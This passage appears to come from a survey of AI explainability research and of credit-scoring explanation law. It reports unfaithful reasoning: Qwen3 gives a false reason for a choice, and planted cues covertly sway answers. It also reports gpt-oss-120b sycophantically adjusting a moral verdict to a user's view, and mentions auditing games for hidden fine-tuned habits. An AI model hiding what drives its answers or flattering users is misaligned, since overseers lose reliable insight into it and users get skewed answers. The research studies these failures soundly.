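The plain template beat the rewritten prose by a wide margin, so fluency did not help. Reasoning given before the answer helped most, but much of what it conveyed was about the passage rather than the model. When GPT-5 mini used Llama's reasoning to predict the other two models' answers, it still gained 18.2 points on average, about three quarters of its gain when predicting Llama's own answers.

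One of Hong and Roth's examples shows how this can happen. GPT-5 mini had to predict a model's answer to a question about when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. Without an explanation, it predicted 1890. In its reasoning, the model had noted that the passage mentioned an Office of Western Medicine but no Eastern one. Given this reasoning, GPT-5 mini correctly predicted that the model would give no answer. The reasoning nearly states the answer, and would have done so whichever model had written it.

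Mayne and colleagues found the opposite ranking in the Qwen 3 family, where explanations written for the user helped predictors more than the chain of thought did. The models' chains of thought were more than five times as long as the explanations, which may have made the relevant details harder to find. The tasks also differ. In reading comprehension, reasoning about one question can include the answer to the next question on the same passage, while a diagnosis of one patient does not include the diagnosis of another.

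Hong and Roth also trained small student models to imitate the three models' answers, with and without their explanations. Ranking the chain-of-thought results by how much the students improved gave much the same order as using GPT-5 mini, but for explanations based on attributions the agreement was weak or even negative. Hong and Roth leave open how closely either kind of automated reader matches a person.

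### Training models to write more predictive reasoning

If a second model can score explanations automatically, developers can also train models to raise the score. Hase and Potts (2026) tried this in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, with models of up to 235 billion parameters. They used planted cues, which still changed the open models' answers. The cues used in training changed gpt-oss-120b's answers to general-knowledge questions 35% of the time.

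The training works as follows:

1. The model answers a question with a cue and the same question without it.
2. A second model reads the cued question, the reasoning and the answer, and predicts the answer without the cue.
3. If the prediction is wrong, the model rewrites its reasoning to state the cue's influence, trying up to ten times until the second model predicts correctly.
4. Further training makes reasoning that led to correct predictions more likely and reasoning that led to wrong ones less likely.

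In one example, a user had eaten the last donut although her husband had said he was saving it. She asked whether this was morally unacceptable and added that she thought it wasn't. gpt-oss-120b answered that it was unacceptable when the prompt left out her opinion, but that it wasn't when the prompt included it. Before training, the model noted her view in its reasoning but justified its answer by calling the matter minor. After training, it wrote that people would typically judge the act unacceptable, but added, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective".

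The trained model still deferred to the user. Hase and Potts tried to change whether a model's reasoning reveals the evidence it relies on, not which evidence it relies on.

Hase and Potts scored the results by multiplying the share of influenced answers that the reader caught by the share of uninfluenced answers that it correctly cleared, then taking the square root. A reader that caught half of the influenced answers and cleared 98% of the others would score 70%. The score rose by 31 to 48 points on the four main datasets, and they report a headline figure of 35 points. On one dataset, the reader caught 12% of influenced answers before training and 87% afterwards, with a false alarm rate below 3%.

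The benefits were much smaller for ordinary changes to a question, such as asking about a different substance or replacing "most" with "least". Accuracy rose by about 2 points, and on two of the four main datasets the rise came from the answers becoming easier to predict, not from better reasoning. Training on cues did not help with ordinary changes, and training on ordinary changes did not help with cues.

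Even among cues, training carried over poorly to those that pointed away from an answer, such as a note marking one option as incorrect. When Hase and Potts trained a model on this kind of cue, its score rose only from 53% to 57%, compared with a rise from 34% to 72% for cues that pointed towards an answer.

The trained reasoning gives readers correct information about how the model responds to the cues it covers, but it is weaker evidence of how the model decides. In the donut example, the reasoning describes the model reaching one verdict and then changing it out of deference. The experiment confirms that the user's opinion changed the answer, but not that the model took those two steps. The model learned to write such accounts because they made its answers predictable.

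### Explaining behaviour found in real conversations

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, looked for surprising behaviour in ordinary use and then searched for its cause. In experiments with a planted cue, by contrast, the researcher knows in advance what might have changed the answer. Their system, CHIVE, runs a model 30 times on each of several thousand prompts, most of them from real conversations with chatbots. Another language model reads the responses and flags anything unexpected. An agent then edits the prompt, typically in 10 to 15 ways for each behaviour, and measures how often the behaviour occurs after each edit. Finally, a separate judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

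In one case, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain a program containing this function:

```
function randomNum(max, min) {
  return Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min;
}
```

`Math.random()` gives a number from 0 up to but not including 1. With a `max` of 10 and a `min` of 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 when the agent renamed `max` and `min` to `a` and `b`.

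Further edits narrowed down the cause. Renaming either parameter alone removed most of the errors, so most of them depended on the two names appearing together. Calling the parameters `upper` and `lower` produced errors 57% of the time. Removing the rest of the program made little difference, and a comment explaining what the two parameters did reduced the error rate only from 87% to 73%.

These experiments show a lot about how Gemma's output responds to changes in the prompt, but not what happens inside Gemma when it processes the names. Karvonen and colleagues explicitly define an explanation as a claim about behaviour that experiments can test, not an account of the model's internal computation.

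CHIVE also found written reasoning that gave the wrong cause. When a user asked Qwen3 8B to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them, the model always included *Phineas and Ferb*, which was first on the list. Its reasoning mentioned that the show had been a big hit, but when the agent moved the show to the end of the list, Qwen3 chose it in only 4 of 30 responses.

The models' own explanations of such behaviour, written after the fact, did not help other models predict the effects of edits. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that Mayne and colleagues got better results because they studied classifications of structured records rather than odd behaviour on open-ended prompts. A patient's record has only a few features to mention in an explanation, while a long conversation contains many possible causes of the behaviour.

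Karvonen and colleagues then trained two models to write explanations like the agent's. This training helped weaker readers but made stronger ones less accurate, because the explanations confidently described specific effects that were often wrong. Testing only weak readers would have made the training look successful.

### Tools that read a model's activations

Karvonen and colleagues built a test of interpretability tools from the same experiments. They turned the edits into claims that a particular edit would change how often a behaviour occurred by at least 30 percentage points. To avoid borderline cases, they counted a claim as true only if the rate had moved by at least 50 points and as false only if it had moved by at most 15. A predictor read the conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true.

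Some predictors could also use a tool that reads the model's activations, up to five times per claim:

- An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.
- A natural-language autoencoder writes a description of the activations at a chosen point in the text.
- A sparse autoencoder breaks the activations down into features, each with a short label.

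The table shows the results for 1,294 claims about Gemma 3 27B. Each figure is the chance that the predictor gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen true claim than to a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
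| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any of the predictors, and two of the tools made Gemini's predictions much worse. The result was the same for a second model, Qwen3 8B. Allowing more uses of the tools made no difference, and neither did an overnight search by another AI model for better instructions and settings.

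The predictors did use the tools. In one case, a user asked what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel the user had not mentioned, that of the famous streamer "xqc". Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated function in the prompt, but the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions were about famous streamers. From this, the predictor inferred that changing the default would have little effect, and it lowered its probability that the behaviour would change from 0.56 to 0.32, but changing the default eliminated the behaviour.

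Other readings helped the predictor. In one case, Gemma wrongly explained a piece of code as a trick to stop the compiler from optimising it. The tool's descriptions repeatedly mentioned that idea but not the surrounding code, which suggested that Gemma had memorised the association. The predictor correctly raised its probability that the mistake would persist without the surrounding code, from 0.25 to 0.72. Across all the claims, the readings helped the predictor about as much as they hurt it.

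The tools' main shortcoming was that they described concepts without connecting them. The natural-language autoencoder's output described the relevant feature as a cause of the behaviour in only three of 479 cases where an edit changed the behaviour. It often mentioned both the feature and the behaviour, but the predictor could already see both in the conversation.

### Why the tools had worked on planted behaviours

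Similar tools had done well in auditing games, where researchers fine-tune a model to have a hidden habit or secret and an auditor tries to discover it. In one game, the model has a secret word that it must not reveal. Auditors can succeed by checking which concepts are active just before the model replies and picking out any that don't appear in the conversation.

This works because narrow fine-tuning leaves something unusual in the activations. Gemma's mistake about the random numbers had no such sign, because two ordinary words in the prompt caused it. Anyone reading the prompt could see those words, but not how they affected the answer. So a tool's success at finding planted behaviours is weak evidence that it can explain natural ones.

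Karvonen and colleagues offer several possible reasons for the failure. Activations may not contain enough information to determine causes, in which case researchers would need to study the model's weights or circuits. Or the activations may contain it, but current tools don't extract it or the predictors use the wrong queries.

The test also excluded an important group of methods, including activation patching, by letting predictors read the activations but not change them. Predictors couldn't make changes because editing the prompt would reveal the correct answer, and changing the activations might come close to doing so. The result is therefore not evidence against explanations based on interventions, although several mechanisms can fit the same evidence from those too. The restriction also means that nobody knows the best possible score, since some effects may be impossible to predict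 without running the experiment.

Nobody would need these tools for the task in the test, because anyone who can run the model can make the edit and see what happens. The tools matter most when no such experiment is available, for example when developers want to know whether a model behaved well because it recognised a test but did not say so. Karvonen and colleagues present their task as a stand-in for such questions. A tool that fails on questions researchers can check deserves less trust on the others, but the two kinds of question may differ in ways that affect how well the tool works.

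Even if such tools are meant to suggest hypotheses rather than confirm them, as their defenders might argue, an auditor could have thought of the hypothesis without them in four published cases. In each case, the natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a behaviour. In one, a model had answered an English prompt in Russian because of faulty training data. Karvonen and colleagues gave two older Claude models only a description of each behaviour and asked for five possible causes. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. Four cases are too few to show that the tools never suggest anything new.

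### Whether models have special knowledge of themselves

A model's explanation of its own answer might draw on information that no outside observer has, which researchers call privileged access. If a model has this access, its explanations could reveal things about its decisions that even a very capable second model could not work out from the first model's outputs.

Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer, then checking how well the predictors did. The original explanations gave a higher NSG in all five families, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 family, the NSG was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with the replacements. The replacements therefore provided between 88% and 95% of the gain, even though each came from a model that was explaining its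 own answer and had no information about the model whose behaviour the predictors had to guess.

Some of the difference could come from hidden reasoning that a model can use when it writes its explanation. But the Gemma 3 models, which do not produce such reasoning, also had an advantage, though it was the smallest of the five.

Karvonen and colleagues looked for privileged access in a different way. They trained Qwen3 8B on 23,944 claims about whether a given edit would change its behaviour, each paired with the correct answer. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on the same claims about Qwen3, then tested both models on new ones. If Qwen3 had privileged access, it should have done better than Llama, but it did not. Llama had no advantage either when they reversed the roles. All four trained models came close to or matched Claude Opus 4.8, which had no such training and only read the conversations.

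The two results are compatible because the outside models had different amounts of evidence. In the swapping test, the outside model had not learned from the behaviour of the model it replaced, and shared only a single answer with it. In the training test, it had thousands of examples of the other model's behaviour. A model may have more information about itself than an unprepared outside model does, but the outside model can acquire the same information by observation.

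Mayne and colleagues go further and conclude that the explanations contain information that nobody could derive from a model's inputs and outputs. But their test did not give the other models a record of those inputs and outputs to learn from. They also acknowledge, in a summary of their work, that a model might have learned facts about itself during training without being able to inspect its own reasoning.

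The null result is also limited because Karvonen and colleagues tested two fairly small models and asked for yes-or-no predictions instead of explanations. They note that on the narrower question of whether a planted cue had changed an answer, Li and colleagues did find privileged access with the same pair of models, while Binder and colleagues had found none with a different pair. The effect may be fragile. Alternatively, a model may need to learn its general habits from many examples before inside information can improve its predictions, and the training may have been too short for this on such varied behaviour.

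An experiment combining the two designs could help settle the matter. An outside model would study a large record of another model's answers and then explain new ones. Predictors would compare these explanations with the other model's own. If the other model's own explanations still helped predictors more, it would be harder to attribute their advantage to facts an observer could have learned.

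## A credit decision in court: which kind of explanation the law accepts

Researchers can choose which definition of interpretability to test, but a company that refuses someone credit may have to give whatever explanation the law requires. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), considered what that explanation must be in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month phone contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her as not creditworthy.

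CK wanted to know how the company had reached this result. The company told her that it had given equal weight to certain socio-demographic data. The score it sent her showed very good credit standing, which contradicted the assessment behind the refusal.

She relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. Under Article 22, people can contest many decisions that a computer makes about them without human involvement, and Article 15(1)(h) entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Dun & Bradstreet had not itself refused the contract. But in a 2023 judgment on the German credit agency Schufa, the CJEU had held that a score counts as an automated decision if another company draws strongly on it.

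An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had failed to give CK this information. The company told her nothing more, but Vienna's city council refused to enforce the ruling, saying the company had already told her enough. CK then went to the Vienna Administrative Court, which asked the CJEU for guidance on exactly what the company had to tell her.

### What the expert wanted CK to receive

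The Vienna court appointed an expert, who listed the minimum information that CK needed:

- her personal data that went into each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula that produced the score
- the value that the company gave her for each factor
- the exact intervals within which different data receive the same value.

With this list, CK or someone helping her could have recalculated the score, worked out how any change in her data would have affected it, and compared it with the score the company reported. The list therefore contains everything needed to meet the response definition, provided that the formula is the one the company used.

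To check that, the expert also wanted CK to see scores the company had calculated for other people by the same rule during the six months before and after hers. According to Richard de la Tour (2024), the Advocate General who advised the CJEU before it decided *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the expert asked for at least 25 comparable cases, without anonymisation.

One person's score is not enough to identify the formula behind it. Suppose CK had 2 points for age, 5 for address and 3 for sex, and a score of 10. Adding the points gives 10, but so does multiplying her age points by five and ignoring the rest. The score of another customer with 4, 1 and 3 points would distinguish the two formulas, because the first would give 8 and the second 20.

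Even 25 matching cases would not show how the program calculates the scores, since a lookup table could return the same scores. But they would have been a good test of the company's claim about equal weighting.

### A standard stated in terms of understanding

The CJEU started from the purpose of the right in Article 15(1)(h) rather than adopting the expert's list. That purpose is to let people contest automated decisions, which they cannot do properly unless they understand the reasons for them (paragraphs 55 and 56). The court concluded that the article entitles people to an explanation of how the decision-making mechanism works and of its result (paragraph 57).

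Lawyers had long disputed whether the GDPR contained a right to an explanation, because it mentions explaining a decision only in a recital, a non-binding introductory passage. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the view of Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles, who argued in 2017 that the GDPR's various rights together required explanation in practice.

Under paragraph 58, the company must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, in a concise and intelligible form. The word "actually" means the explanation must be faithful, so the standard is close to the understanding definition. Paragraph 61 requires only a description that lets the person understand *which* of her data the company used. The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she must be able to understand how the company used them, but a press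 release has no legal force.

In paragraph 59, the judges reject both a complex formula on its own and a detailed description of every step of the process, because neither would be concise and intelligible enough. The apartment-pricing experiments offer some support for this, since showing participants all eight weights made their guesses worse.

But unlike the participants, CK could have taken a formula to an expert. The CJEU asks whether the person herself can understand the explanation. A formula can fail that test even if it would let her adviser expose a mistake, while a simple statement might pass even if neither of them can check it.

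### Paragraph 62 and information about responses

For credit profiles like CK's, paragraph 62 allows the national court to find it "sufficiently transparent and intelligible" to tell her how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result. This describes how the model's output responds to changed inputs, much like the 2017 proposal to tell refused applicants what income would have got them a loan.

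How far this relaxes the standard depends on how one reads paragraph 62. Under paragraph 58, an explanation must cover the procedure and principles (content) and be concise, transparent and intelligible (form). Paragraph 62 repeats only words about form. On a narrow reading, describing variations is a clear way to present part of an explanation, but the company must still describe its procedure. On a broad reading, describing the variations is enough.

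The narrow reading has more support in the text. The press release describes information about variations as a way to meet the requirements of transparency and intelligibility, and the CJEU's formal answer in paragraph 66 repeats the demand for the procedure and principles without mentioning variations. Still, the judges left the decision in CK's case to the court in Vienna, and paragraph 62 does not state that a company must add anything else.

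Official and professional advice differs in emphasis. Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the financial industry within two weeks of the judgment. It treated information about how changed inputs would affect the result as something companies could also provide, but insisted that every explanation concern the individual case. The law firm Arthur Cox, in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, advises companies that assess creditworthiness to be prepared to provide information about changed inputs. The federation of German consumer organisations, vzbv, notes that the CJEU did not specify what information an explanation must include.

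*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) argues that an explanation should cover the wider context of a decision, not only the algorithm or its weights. If a company tells an applicant that a different address would have improved her score, she learns how the model responds, but not why a lender should judge her by her address. She may need to know why to contest the decision. The paper also reports that an appeal court in Amsterdam required only the aggregate weights of the factors. These weights describe the model in general but may not show why one person received a particular score.

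### What CK could not have checked

Suppose Dun & Bradstreet had told CK that five more years at her address would have raised her score by 10 points. She could not have run the program to check this. If the company had based the statement on feature attributions, the statement could have been wrong even if nobody meant to mislead her. An accurate list of single changes could still omit a combination that mattered, as with the lender's program.

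The statement might also have described the wrong assessment. The company could have given accurate information about the favourable score it sent her, but this information would not have explained the unfavourable score the operator received.

According to the CJEU, if CK did not receive the profile that the operator used, she can obtain it through her general right of access to her data (paragraph 64). If that profile and the one she received give different results, Dun & Bradstreet must explain the difference and the procedure that produced the real assessment (paragraph 65). Showing her how changed inputs would alter the result of one profile would not be enough for that explanation.

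Advocate General Richard de la Tour had proposed that the information should be complete enough for CK to verify its accuracy and to check that there was a causal link between the company's method and her result. The CJEU's answer does not include this requirement, although the Vienna court had asked specifically about verification.

The proposal would have left CK with little to check the explanation against, because the Advocate General also thought that companies need not disclose their algorithms or, in principle, other people's data. The Advocate General conceded, however, that verification may sometimes require additional information that affects other people's rights.

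If a company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give that information to the regulator or court, which decides how much to pass on to the person (paragraphs 74 and 76). The CJEU rejected an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret (paragraph 75). A regulator or judge who receives the formula could compare it with the company's explanation, but the CJEU requires the disclosure so that they can balance the competing interests. It does not order them to test the model.

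### How later courts applied the judgment

Two months later, a regional court in Bavaria ordered a credit agency to tell a claimant, for each item of data, what her score would have been without it (LG Bayreuth, *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall*, 2025). If several similar items made no difference individually, the agency had to leave them all out together and report the resulting score. The claimant had applied to several banks for loans of about €2,500 to €3,000, and all had refused. The court found that the agency's disclosures did not show which data affected her scores, in which direction or how strongly.

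The instruction about similar items covers some cases of overdetermination, such as two unpaid bills that are each enough to reduce a score to its minimum. The order would not cover an unpaid bill and a recent house move that were each enough to do the same, because those are not similar items. Leaving out an item also differs from changing it, because the result of leaving it out depends on how the program treats missing data.

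The Bayreuth judges cited the CJEU's demand for the procedure and principles, but most of what they ordered concerns how the output responds to changed inputs. An administrative court in Wiesbaden required more. PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* reports that the case concerned a score of 85.96%, which a bank classed as "significantly increased to high risk" before it refused a €5,000 loan. In November 2025 the court held that Schufa must rank the factors by their influence and explain how changes to the data would alter the score. Schufa must also explain why those kinds of data help to predict creditworthiness, which no list of the model's responses could show because the explanation depends on facts about the world as well as the model. Schufa does not have to reveal its formula, and the court permitted an appeal.

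Other courts have been less demanding. In a judgment of 4 April 2025, published in the Bavarian state database Gesetze Bayern (2025), a court in Munich held that a credit agency does not have to explain its logic if there is no automated decision under Article 22, and that it can protect its algorithm as a trade secret. Another court, in a judgment published in the same database, refused for the same reason to order disclosure of a score's parameters and weights. The CJEU's judgment permits a court to withhold such details after weighing the interests in a particular case, but not under a blanket rule.

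Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), has also limited who can use the right. A man had asked a credit agency to explain its scoring after a mail-order company looked up his score. A lower court ruled in his favour because such scores could lead to an automatic refusal of payment by invoice or instalments. In June 2026 the Verwaltungsgerichtshof overturned that ruling because the lower court had not established that anyone had made a concrete decision about him based on the score. People therefore cannot use this right just to find out how a model might treat them in future.

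Schufa has since changed its scoring system. According to PPC Land, it announced in April 2025 that it would replace more than 250 possible factors with 12 and publish the points for each so that people could calculate their own scores. The published points should meet both definitions for anyone who can add them up. But vzbv (2026) reviewed cases from consumer advice centres between March and May 2026 and found people who could not find out why their scores had fallen, although their finances and payment behaviour had not changed.

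These cases came from people who had sought advice, so they do not show how common the problem is. It may arise because a table of points explains the new score but not why it differs from the old one. CK faced a similar problem with her two assessments.

### The reasons American lenders must give

American lenders owe refused applicants less information. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires them to state the principal reasons for a refusal. Saying that the applicant failed to achieve a qualifying score is not enough.

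In *Comment for 1002.9*, its official interpretation of the rule, the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) requires lenders to give reasons that accurately describe the factors they actually considered or scored. Lenders need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, a notice can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the period was too short.

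A notice like this can be accurate and still satisfy neither definition. The applicant learns which factors mattered, but not how the lender combined them or what change would have led to approval.

The CFPB accepts several methods for choosing the principal reasons from a scoring system. A lender may choose the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of applicants who only just passed, or of all applicants. In the following invented example, the pass mark is 60.

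| | Payment history | Length of residence | Existing debt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | 20 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
| Average of those who just passed | 22 | 18 | 21 | 61 |
| Average of all applicants | 35 | 15 | 25 | 75 |

As with SHAP, the result depends on whose average the lender uses. The applicant's largest shortfall is 8 points for length of residence when compared with people who just passed, but 15 points for payment history when compared with all applicants. Raising the residence points to 18 would bring the total only to 58, still a refusal, while raising the payment history points to 35 would bring it to 65. The lender could list both factors, but neither comparison shows which change would reverse the decision.

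The CFPB issued guidance on credit decisions that use complex algorithms in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). A second circular (CFPB, 2023) added that lenders using AI could not rely on the reasons in the agency's sample forms if those reasons were inaccurate. The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*).

The underlying duty was still in the regulation in August 2026, according to the version on CustomsMobile, a website that republishes federal rules. A lender cannot simply tick the closest reason on a form if it used a different factor. The rule makes no exception for lenders whose models make the reasons hard to identify.

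### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU AI Act's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024) creates a further right to explanation, which covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Leaseurope, the leasing industry's federation, notes in *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) that systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk.

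Article 86 can apply when a loan officer makes the final decision, whereas the GDPR provisions in CK's case concern solely automated decisions. Article 86 requires the organisation to explain the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision.

That wording doesn't clearly require an explanation of the model. A bank might reply that a credit score made up half of its assessment and that an officer refused the loan because the overall result was too low. The applicant would understand the bank's procedure, but not how the model calculated the score or how a higher income would change it. Courts could still interpret the "main elements" of a decision to include the reasons for the score.

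The duty also falls on the deployer, the organisation that uses the AI system. If that were the phone operator in a case like CK's, it might know nothing about the score except its value.

It is unclear when people can start to rely on Article 86. The original date was 2 August 2026, according to the annotated text of the EU AI Act's *Article 86*. In July 2026, an amending law postponed the obligations for this group of high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), but SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* notes that the Act's general application date has not changed.

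Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed obligations, which suggests that it already applies. But it depends on a system's classification as high-risk, so a deployer could argue that the delay affects it too. And it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. Someone in CK's position would therefore still have to rely mainly on the GDPR.
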